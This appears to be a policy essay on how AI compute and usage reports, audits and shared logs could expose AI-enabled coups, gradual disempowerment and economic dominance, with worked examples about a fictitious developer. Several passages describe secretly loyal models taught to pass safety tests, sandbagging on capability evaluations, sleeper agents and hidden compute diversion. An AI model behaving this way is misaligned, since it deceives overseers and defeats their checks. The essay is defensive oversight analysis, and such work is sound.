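Ordinary management decisions could produce AI that openly obeys a leader. Forethought imagines a company that trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and has it follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. The AI would then obey an order to build a secret loyalty into its successors, unless a law forbade it. Forethought also imagines armed forces that train robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority.

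A usage report would reveal neither flaw, because a robot needs the same compute no matter who it obeys. The warning would have to come from the model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. Forethought wants developers to publish at least a redacted version, with evidence of how well the model follows it. The usage report could also show that people were checking less of the AI's work, which would leave fewer people able to refuse an order. In 2024, South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and their refusal probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

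Secret loyalties are harder to notice. Davidson suggests that the team that runs a model's final training could add a stage without reporting it. If the same team could read the code for the company's safety tests, it could also teach the model to pass them. The loyalty can spread to a model's successors, so by the time the armed forces inspected a weapon's software, the original tampering might be several generations back, in a model that no customer ever used. Auditors would need the training records of those internal models, and a public summary would be of little use.

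Exclusive access is the easiest to detect, since a report that lists users would show that only one office runs the newest model. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could deliberately perform badly on tests, so the capability report might understate the model's abilities. The compute figures could reveal this, because executives have little reason to devote 40,000 H100-equivalents to a model that does badly on every test.

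### Six months at Larkfield

Suppose the executives of Larkfield, the fictitious developer, secretly train a model and leave it out of both reports. Each month they give it more of the 100,000 H100-equivalents that Larkfield uses for internal inference, and they label those chips "AI research". At first they take chips only from the real researchers, so the reported figure for AI research stays at 40,000. From the fifth month they take chips from product engineering instead.

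| Month | Chips running the unreported model | Chips left for real AI research | Reported as "AI research" | Copies of the unreported model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 | 37,500 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 75,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 225,000 |
| 6 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

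The last column uses the earlier central estimate of 7.5 copies per H100-equivalent.

In the first month, only people who can read the job logs could notice. An auditor working inside Larkfield might find jobs running a model that isn't in the capability report. If the executives had given that model the name of a known one, the auditor would have to compare a digital fingerprint of its weights with the fingerprint on file.

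By the third month the researchers have lost a quarter of their chips, and their jobs are waiting longer. They don't know why, but one of them could ask the auditor. At the end of that month the board, legislators and officials receive the quarterly report, which shows AI research using its usual 40,000 H100-equivalents. The report would falsely reassure anyone who read it without talking to the researchers. If the auditor talked to them, the board could still stop the jobs that had taken their chips, preserve the weights and suspend the executives before the model had run on more than a tenth of the internal inference chips.

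In the fourth month, the researchers have half their usual capacity, and the executives need a good excuse. Some employees may complain publicly or resign.

The second quarterly report, at the end of the sixth month, shows that AI research used an average of 50,000 H100-equivalents, and about 60,000 in its busiest week. Legislators could now summon the executives, government departments could suspend their contracts, and a court could order Larkfield to keep its records. The public would learn that the largest internal user's share had risen from 40 to 50 per cent, but under the publication schedule proposed earlier, it would not learn which department that was for another three months. Rival companies would see only what the public saw. The cloud company would notice nothing all year, because Larkfield would be renting the same 400,000 H100-equivalents.

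If AI takes years to improve much, a six-month delay may not be disastrous. The executives would have 300,000 copies of a model perhaps half a year ahead of everyone else's, and other people would still have time to respond. But suppose AI has sped up research so much that a year's progress now takes four weeks. The first quarterly report would then arrive after more than three years' worth of progress, and the second after more than six. Even an alert that took one day would arrive after about two weeks' worth. By then, the executives might be able to defeat an investigation in ways the investigators could not foresee. In that case, outsiders would need to be able to stop the project before it started.

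### Approval and shared logs

Forethought wants AI research that uses a lot of compute to require approval from more people, both because of the danger of undetectable secret loyalties and because such projects are more likely to produce powerful models without safeguards. It also wants reviewers to examine these projects in more depth.

Safety researchers train models with hidden goals to find out whether auditors can detect them. An AI assistant may be unable to tell their work from a plotter's, so simply banning such training wouldn't work. Forethought suggests allowing the work but logging it and later comparing it with the researcher's official duties. Alternatively, the AI could refuse to help until several people had approved the work.

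If Larkfield had required signed approval for any project above 1,000 H100-equivalents, the unreported model would have needed it in the first month. The program that assigns jobs to chips could block any large job without the signatures. At least one signature would have to come from someone the chief executive can't dismiss, or executives could approve each other's projects. Executives might also split the work into many small jobs, so the program would have to add up the compute for all jobs that used the same model.

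Organisations that can all use a model for cyber operations can each defend themselves and judge what the others might be able to do, but if only one has access, the rest need another way to find out what it is doing, such as shared logs. A log kept over several weeks would show, for example, whether a user who found software flaws reported them to anyone who could fix them. Forethought wants several people, assisted by AI, to review such logs, and it wants strong evidence that the model under review can't break into the monitoring system.

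AI systems themselves could give a faster warning. Forethought proposes that developers configure them to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. The alerts could go out within minutes, but plotters who could retrain the model would probably remove the feature.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before attackers gain similar tools. Partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, according to the post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* notes that government agencies such as the National Security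 Agency also had access.

Anthropic chose the first partners, but it soon had to share the decision. When it proposed adding about 70 organisations, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some officials also worried that Anthropic had too little compute to serve them without hampering the government's use. A usage report would have let legislators check that concern by comparing how much compute Anthropic used for Mythos and for everything else, and seeing how much of the Mythos share went to the government.

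The government took much more control in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for the public. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared users could get around the models' safeguards, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

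Two weeks later Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to a second letter. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but the letter gave no details, according to Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). A few days later the department lifted its ban on Fable 5, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

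The public learned roughly how many organisations could use Mythos, who some of them were, and which department had decided. A usage report would also have shown how much each organisation used the model, for what purposes, and which people inside Anthropic could run it. The same information would be useful for GPT-6 Astra, whose strongest cyber features OpenAI limited to a small group of testers in September.

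*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that models like Mythos make some coups more plausible because they would take fewer people to carry out. A small group with early access could find weaknesses in important infrastructure, disrupt it during a disputed election, and use its political connections to claim authority. Glasswing reduces this danger by letting defenders repair their systems first. But it also lets one private company decide who can defend themselves, without agreed criteria or democratic accountability.

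A commenter on the post, who claims hacking experience, thinks that people can already break into important systems with ordinary tools and that the break-in is rarely the decisive step. If so, Mythos raises the risk of a coup less than its technical abilities suggest. The commenter also asks whether a Glasswing partner who found a valuable flaw would report it or secretly sell it. An auditor couldn't tell from usage figures, but could compare the flaws in the model's logs with those the partner had reported.

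### Could a visible lead provoke a scramble?

The same commenter compares a powerful private model to a radio station in Libya in 1969, the year of Muammar Gaddafi's coup, and argues that somebody will want to seize the model because it is unique. The commenter sees only three possible outcomes: someone who holds or wants political power takes control of the model, the company uses it to gain power for itself, or the model stops being unique because the company releases it or rivals catch up. In the commenter's view, the pressure grows the longer the company keeps the model private.

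This is an argument against withholding a model, but it also raises a problem for disclosure. If a report showed that one company was far ahead, ambitious officials, generals and foreign governments would know which company to threaten, infiltrate or take over.

The events of 2026 partly fit this prediction. Within three months of announcing Mythos, Anthropic had lost much of its freedom to decide who could use its strongest models. But the government may have acted purely out of concern for security, and several of its agencies were already using Mythos, so they didn't need a public report to learn that it was valuable.

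A head of state can usually learn about a leading model through contracts, intelligence agencies or a direct demand. Legislators, judges and journalists have fewer ways to find out, so keeping the lead secret would mostly disadvantage the people who might restrain him. The objection that disclosure could tempt someone to seize power is stronger for foreign rivals and for factions that would otherwise know nothing. It is also stronger when progress is fast, because a lead of a few weeks might then seem worth a large risk. Developers could reduce the temptation by giving the public only a general description of the model. Letting several independent groups use the model would reduce it more, because seizing one company would then give less of an advantage.

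### Governments and armed forces

Armed forces already use these models. According to Forethought's policy paper, Claude was reportedly involved in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets during fighting with Iran. The paper also describes a recent executive order that gives parts of the US government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

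Contracts can reveal what the armed forces want permission to do. In February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop these limits. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it* reports that by April the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and barred it from new contracts, and that Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Other departments could still buy from Anthropic.

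Outsiders learned what Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about because Anthropic published its position. Another company might have accepted the Pentagon's terms quietly. Outsiders wouldn't have to rely on companies to disclose such terms if governments published the permitted and prohibited uses in every large AI contract, with redactions for secret operations.

Forethought's coup report argues that contracts make good safeguards because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could not rewrite the company's terms, but it could punish the company for them and look for a supplier with fewer objections. Contract limits would be stronger if several leading developers insisted on the same ones.

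Even a published contract would not show whether the government kept to it. Forethought's policy paper points out that contracts often require "zero data retention", meaning the company may not keep the government's requests or the model's answers. The company might still count tokens for billing, but it couldn't tell whether they were used to translate documents or compile files on protesters. Classification also keeps the purpose from the public and most legislators, and the public inventories of federal AI use leave out the military. A model specification would at least show what the model should refuse to do. But the model used on a classified network might have a different specification, so legislators with security clearance would need to see that one too.

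Since the company can't keep the logs, the government would have to. Forethought's paper proposes that Congress:

- require agencies to log their AI use comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records;
- have software flag suspicious AI behaviour to congressional committees or to a body like the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance;
- let whistleblowers in national security jobs talk to Congress;
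- give the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, more capacity to examine military and intelligence AI.

Congress could include such rules in the defence and intelligence bills it passes every year. Forethought also expected more interest in oversight if the president's opponents gained control of Congress, as they did in November 2026. Currently, a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, but an administration could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose models.

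The weakness of all these proposals is that the president directs the agencies that would keep the logs. He could classify a flagged entry, dismiss the official who flagged it, or order a unit to use a system that keeps no log. Copies should therefore go automatically to people he can't dismiss, such as the senior committee members of both parties. Even that might fail if the takeover were slow. Davidson describes how Venezuela's leaders filled the courts and the legislature with loyalists over many years, after which a report to either would have achieved little. Logs are most useful early on, while the recipients are still independent.

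### Where audits and shared access would do more

If a brief retraining run is enough to create a secret loyalty, no usage report will reveal it, and somebody will have to examine the model. Davidson considers this the most important technical problem in preventing AI-enabled coups. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a certain date or signal, but mostly to study models that become dangerous by accident. Few researchers have tested whether auditors can find a loyalty that a skilled person has tried to hide.

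That probably depends on what the plotter and the auditor can each see and change. A plotter might only be able to post text online and hope the developer trains on it, or might be able to edit the training code. The auditor might see all the code and data, or only the finished model. Davidson wants researchers to find out in which of these situations the auditor reliably wins, so that developers can organise training accordingly.

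He also suggests that developers deposit a copy of each model's weights in a secure place outside the company. Auditors could test the copy again years later with better methods, and a plotter couldn't destroy the evidence by deleting the original. The usage report would help, because auditors need a list of the models a developer runs to know whether any copies are missing. They could compare fingerprints of the weights to confirm that each deposited copy matches the model in use. The store would be a tempting target for thieves, though.

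Auditors may also need access to AI as good as the developer's. Forethought worries that a company with a large lead could give its AI secret loyalties that nobody with weaker AI could find. Two developers of similar strength could solve part of this problem by auditing each other's models. Davidson imagines a military robot that one company's AI controls and another's can shut down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both AIs.

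When the danger is that only a few people have access to a model, sharing it helps more than reporting on its use. If the president has a superhuman AI political strategist, legislators with access to the same model can ask it what he is likely to do. Forethought recommends making strategic capabilities public where possible, but keeping military ones within a few government bodies. For military AI, the best protection against an army openly loyal to one leader may be to divide command, so that each officer controls only a small group of autonomous weapons or several people have to approve any large operation.

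## Would it help against gradual disempowerment?

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of influence that nobody has to plan, so even accurate usage reports would not expose a culprit, as they might if someone were secretly plotting to seize power. The reports could help people notice the loss early, but people would still need a way to stop it together.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because none of them can work without human labour and thought. According to the paper, this unintended influence matters more but is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

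In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn because companies need their work. If AI did the work, people would no longer earn that money. Companies would also let AI choose investments and suppliers, because close human oversight would slow them down and let rivals overtake them. Workers and employers might stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people less competitive before AI could do the work.

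Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has given them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits could become similarly unresponsive, which is the worry behind the "intelligence curse". It could also police protests with machines instead of officers who might refuse orders. Politicians might stay in office while AI drafted, interpreted and carried out the laws.

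Culture has depended on people too. Customs and beliefs spread from person to person, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI could create and pass on ideas by itself. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a prompt of a few lines could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

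Using one of these systems to correct another can backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost their wages, it would reduce poverty, but citizens would come to depend on the state at the same time as it stopped depending on them. Companies enriched by automation could also lobby for weaker rules and pay for advertising that made people more comfortable with AI.

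Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up richer than ever but with little say over the future, or in the worst case unable to afford land, energy and food. They know of no concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They also presented the argument at a leading machine learning conference, in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The argument rests on reasoning about incentives and historical comparisons, so it doesn't establish how likely the outcome is.

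### Criticisms and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people losing their wages would not by itself transfer wealth to AI systems, because people would still own the companies and the chips. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. But only a small fraction of people own much capital, so wealth and power would probably become concentrated among them, according to the notes.

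In the notes, the author also doubts that presidents and the heads of leading AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves, especially if truthful AI advisers were warning them. The author guesses that a world in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what its operators intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful goals of its own. If the author is right, usage reports would still be useful, because a small elite could end up with most of the power without plotting to take it.

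One reply is that owning capital at the start may not be enough. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, another co-author expects that property rights won't protect human influence by default, and notes that many existing models assume they will.

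Some critics question whether the outcome would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that well-designed AI could make better decisions than selfish or incompetent people, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, also used the example of the aristocracy, which lost power as the economy grew, a change most people don't regard as bad. Even so, people who wanted to hand decisions over to AI would need to know which ones they had already handed over.

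Giving everyone a loyal AI adviser might not be enough either. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors argues that such advisers might not be able to solve collective action problems, in which each person gains by doing something that harms the group. The author isn't certain, and says it depends on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

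The disagreement that matters most for reporting is about when to act, because waiting is reasonable only if someone is measuring the change. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, because people will understand a slow problem better once it has begun. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that the process would weaken the institutions people use to correct mistakes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

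### What visibility could still do

Companies often announce that they are replacing people with AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives the example of Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Such announcements reveal little about the economy as a whole, and a company that simply stops hiring may announce nothing.

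Regular reports could show how fast the change is happening. If AI does a tenth of an institution's work and that share doubles every year, it will do more than half in about two years and four months. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law and put it into effect would have to start within a few months for the law to apply before then.

Reports could also identify the institutions that have handed decisions over to AI. A person who is refused a benefit may not know whether an official considered the claim or approved an AI's answer in ten seconds. The agency might explain this to anyone who asked, but few people would think to ask.

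Finally, legislators could use agreed figures to set limits. For example, they could require an independent review whenever AI decides more than a fifth of an agency's cases without a person examining them. Without a common way of counting, the agency and its critics would argue about whether it had exceeded the limit.

### Indicators of dependence on people

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, spending by AI without human supervision, the balance between human and AI content in popular media, and AI's role in law, policy and security forces. The table combines some of their proposals with others that would test their argument:

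| Indicator | Could usage reports supply it? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute used by each sector | Yes, if developers and cloud companies record each customer's industry | A sector that uses efficient models looks less dependent than it is |
| AI work compared with human work in an institution | Partly; the institution must add its staff hours | The number of tokens per task varies |
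| Share of government decisions that AI drafts or makes | No; agencies must count them | An official may approve a draft without thinking |
| How often people overrule AI | No; this needs agencies' case records | A fall has several possible causes |
| Spending by AI without human approval | No; this needs payment records | One approval may cover thousands of purchases |
| Labour's share of national income | No; this needs national accounts | People can lose influence while their pay rises |
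| Share of public revenue that comes from wages | No; this needs tax records | A change in tax rates also alters it |

The usage report described earlier focuses on a developer's own staff, but customers matter more for gradual disempowerment. Larkfield, the fictitious developer, uses 100,000 H100-equivalents to serve customers. It could report how much of that compute goes to banks, hospitals, courts and so on, without naming individual institutions. Cloud companies would have to do the same for customers who run open-weight models on rented chips. Institutions that own their chips would have to report for themselves.

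To compare AI work with human work, suppose an agency has 5,000 staff and uses 4 billion tokens a day. If a person's working day is equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, the AI does the work of 500 to 5,000 people, or 10% to 100% of the work the staff do. The token range comes from software tasks, so it may not apply to the agency's work. Changes in token use over time are also hard to interpret, because a better model may do the same task with fewer tokens.

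None of these measures is enough to show that people have lost influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who let AI write all their code may still be in charge of what they make. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in each field and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, similarly finds nothing inherently wrong with deferring to AI. Deference becomes disempowering if, for instance, it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to make value judgements that aren't really their own.

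Work on such measures is at an early stage. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, was set up to collect indicators for the economy, culture and society. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "dependency ratio" that compares the quality of an AI's work alone with the quality of work by a person and the AI together. A ratio between 0.8 and 1 suggests that the person adds little. The paper applies the ratio only in a simulation, with an assumed figure for the AI's quality. Kulveit and colleagues leave open at what point a loss of influence becomes critical, so even accurate indicators would have no known danger level.

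### When overrides fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, and an AI system recommends a decision on each one. Staff review every recommendation and can overrule it. They overrule 20 per cent in the first year and 1 per cent three years later. A usage report would show 100 per cent human review in both years.

If staff never overrule a correct recommendation, the calculation is:

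*override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that staff catch*

At the start, the AI is wrong in 25 per cent of cases and staff catch 80 per cent of its errors. At least three different situations could explain the later figure:

| | AI's error rate | Errors that staff catch | Override rate | Wrong decisions that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 80% | 20% | 5,000 |
| Better AI, careful staff | 1.25% | 80% | 1% | 250 |
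| Same AI, careless staff | 25% | 4% | 1% | 24,000 |
| Better AI, less careful staff | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9,000 |

In the last row, the AI makes less than half as many errors as before, but more wrong decisions stand because staff now trust it too much. In the second row, the fall in overrides is good news. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that research since the 1950s has shown that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields. Staff may also have overruled correct recommendations in the first year, so some of the overrides that no longer happen may have been mistakes.

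To tell these situations apart, an auditor could secretly add 200 false claims with wrong recommendations, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests. Staff would catch about 160 if they were still careful, 20 if they had become less careful, and 8 if they had almost stopped checking. The auditor could also ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the AI's answers. Their decisions would give an estimate of the AI's error rate, provided they agreed with one another.

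Planted cases mostly test for errors the auditor can imagine. A commenter on the same post adds that oversight can fail even when staff notice a problem, because they fear legal liability or because the institution is slow to act. The agency might also manipulate its override rate. If a law required a rate of at least 5 per cent, managers could tell staff to reject a few correct recommendations each day. A legal minimum for the share of planted errors that staff catch would be harder to meet without careful work.

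### Seeing the trend without stopping it

*The AI Layoff Trap* models companies that know exactly where automation is leading and sell to the same workers they replace. Each company gets the full saving from replacing a worker, but all of them share the loss when that worker spends less.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The worker replaces 30 per cent of the lost wages through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 in sales, but if it has ten equal companies, the one that automated the task loses only $3.50 of that.

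Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A company acting alone will automate every task that costs up to $66.50 to fit in ($70 − $3.50), or 66.5 per cent of its tasks. If the ten companies acted together, they would count the whole $35 loss and stop at 35 per cent. By acting separately, they lose about four-fifths of the extra profit automation could have brought.

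Better information doesn't help these companies, because each one earns most by automating, regardless of what the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation would correct the problem, while basic income, retraining and voluntary agreements would not. In this example the tax would be $31.50 per task, the part of the loss that falls on other companies. To set it, a government would need to know how much work companies had automated and how much income workers had lost. Usage reports could help with the first of these.

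The model is about profits and wages, so it can't show that people would be unable to protect their political influence. It also assumes that companies choose only once. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the few leading states and AI companies will face the same choice repeatedly, which would let each hold back as long as the others did. Each would need to see what the others were doing, which comparable usage reports could show. Thousands of ordinary employers could hardly make such an agreement among themselves, so they would need a law.

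Such laws would themselves be under pressure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect companies to look for ways around any limit that costs them money. A country that adopted limits on its own might fall behind those that didn't. They therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as temporary measures. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* calls red tape "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial in the short term".

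People may also prefer not to know that they are losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future in which most people choose AI systems that play down this loss, and treat warnings from those who want truthful AI as attacks on their status. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes how even thoughtful people who take other AI risks seriously avoid engaging with gradual disempowerment. Published figures would be harder to ignore if a law required legislators to debate them whenever an indicator passed a set level.

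Legislators could also protect the ability to stop using AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. The benefits agency could test this by switching off the AI for a week each year and counting how many claims its staff decided correctly. If staff correctly decided 60 per cent of the normal caseload one year and 15 per cent a few years later, the agency would be losing the practical ability to stop using AI, even if it still had the legal right. Legislators could then require it to train more staff and have them decide some claims without AI all year round.

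## Would it help against economic dominance?

If AI takes over much of people's work, a large part of the income they lose may go to one company or country. Usage reports could reveal some early signs of this dominance that sales figures miss, mainly when a developer stops selling its best AI and uses it to run its own businesses instead. The reports would add much less once the company had become enormous.

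### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative. In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. AI that could do all human work, including physical work through robots, might change that, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers, who would produce more output, and bigger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate that much.

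His model uses this equation, in which *Y₀* is an economy's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant:

*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)*

Suppose one economy starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and *k* is 0.01. At first they grow at 2 and 1 per cent a year. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one after 25 years, six times after 40 years, and 51 times after 49 years. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it must stop being accurate before then, but it shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming.

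One objection Davidson considers is that the rest of the world could outgrow a leading country, because countries that trade with one another grow like a single large economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so the countries producing the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To stay ahead, a leader would need more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

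Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, for instance by telling workers in German factories how to build better robots, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made American companies richer. Davidson thinks an alliance might block them to outgrow authoritarian rivals, and so might a small group that had already taken power in a coup.

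Even a country with a huge economy might not be able to dominate others. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the US economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would probably bring technology that could disable those weapons, although he called this speculative.

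### A company that doubles every year

Davidson thinks one company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he finds the idea surprisingly plausible. Suppose a company produces 1 per cent of world output and doubles in size every year, while the rest of the world grows by 5 per cent. The time it needs to reach half of world output is:

*ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 7.1 years*

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

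| Company's starting share | Company's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Doubles every year | 5% a year | 7.1 |
| 0.05% | Doubles every year | 5% a year | 11.8 |
| 1% | Doubles every two years | 5% a year | 15.4 |
| 1% | Doubles every year | 50% a year | 16.0 |
| 1% | Doubles every year | Doubles every year | Never |

World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so 1 per cent is over $1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $68 billion a year. Its contribution to world output was smaller, because that figure excludes what it bought from other companies. Even the second row probably starts from a larger share than Anthropic has now.

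To keep doubling for years, the company would need factories, robots and power stations as well as software. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he expects that soon after AI can do all human work, physical capital will double only about once a year, which would give the company $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later said a company's chances looked better than he had first thought, because it might have far more capable AI by the time it started building.

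Several things could stop it. If rival developers sold similar AI, they would push down the price, and customers would keep more of the gains. Owners of scarce inputs such as land, electricity and chip-making machines could charge more for them. The company would also depend on trade with suppliers in many countries, some of which might refuse to sell. A commenter in the same online discussion doubts that this dependence would last, because the company could keep its best AI for itself, sell the second-best, and use the money to buy materials and labour for its own robot industry. Once that industry could expand without outside help, the company would no longer need customers.

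Taxation could also slow the company's growth. If the company paid for all its growth out of profits, a 50 per cent profit tax would cut that growth from 100 to 50 per cent a year, and the company would take about 13 years instead of seven to reach half of world output. Outside investors could replace some of the lost money. The tax would also make the government depend on the company for revenue.

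### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) examine that dependence in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that if most tax revenue came from a few AI companies, spending on schools, roads and fair courts would no longer pay for itself. The idea comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

The evidence from those countries is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own long-serving autocrat, in power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and is one of the world's richest and happiest countries, but it already had a stable democracy and capable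 officials when it found the oil.

A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* doubted the resource-curse explanation and the comparison between Norway and Congo, and Drago and Laine cited research that supports the explanation. Still, the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggests that governments with the same source of income can have very different outcomes. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it won't run out and could replace soldiers and officials. Votes would still give elected governments a reason to serve people, so the outcome depends heavily on whether elections continue to work.

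Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average wealthy OECD country in 2022. Saudi Arabia gets 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Drago and Laine would regard a shift towards its revenue pattern, or Norway's, as a sign that the curse was taking hold. Tax records would show such a shift better than any usage report. Usage reports could reveal another kind of dependence if they gave the share of each ministry's AI work that runs on one developer's models. A government that got 80 per cent of its AI work from one company would find it hard to break that company up, however little tax the company paid. Davidson expects that a company trying to keep a monopoly might deliberately encourage such reliance.

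### What sales figures leave out

Competition authorities often begin with revenue and market shares, which measure only what a company sells. Suppose Larkfield, the fictitious developer, has 30 per cent of all AI sales. As in an earlier example, it cuts the compute that serves customers from 100,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents and raises its internal inference from 100,000 to 160,000. If its sales fall in proportion and its rivals' sales stay the same, its market share drops to about 15 per cent. Larkfield would look weaker by that measure, even though the AI workforce it uses internally had grown by 60 per cent.

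An authority that saw the compute figures could ask what the extra internal work was for. If Larkfield was generating training data, the authority might take no further action. If Larkfield was designing drugs or trading shares, the authority would know it was entering those industries before it had sold anything in them. The purpose field would need a separate class for each of these businesses, because "product work" could cover them all.

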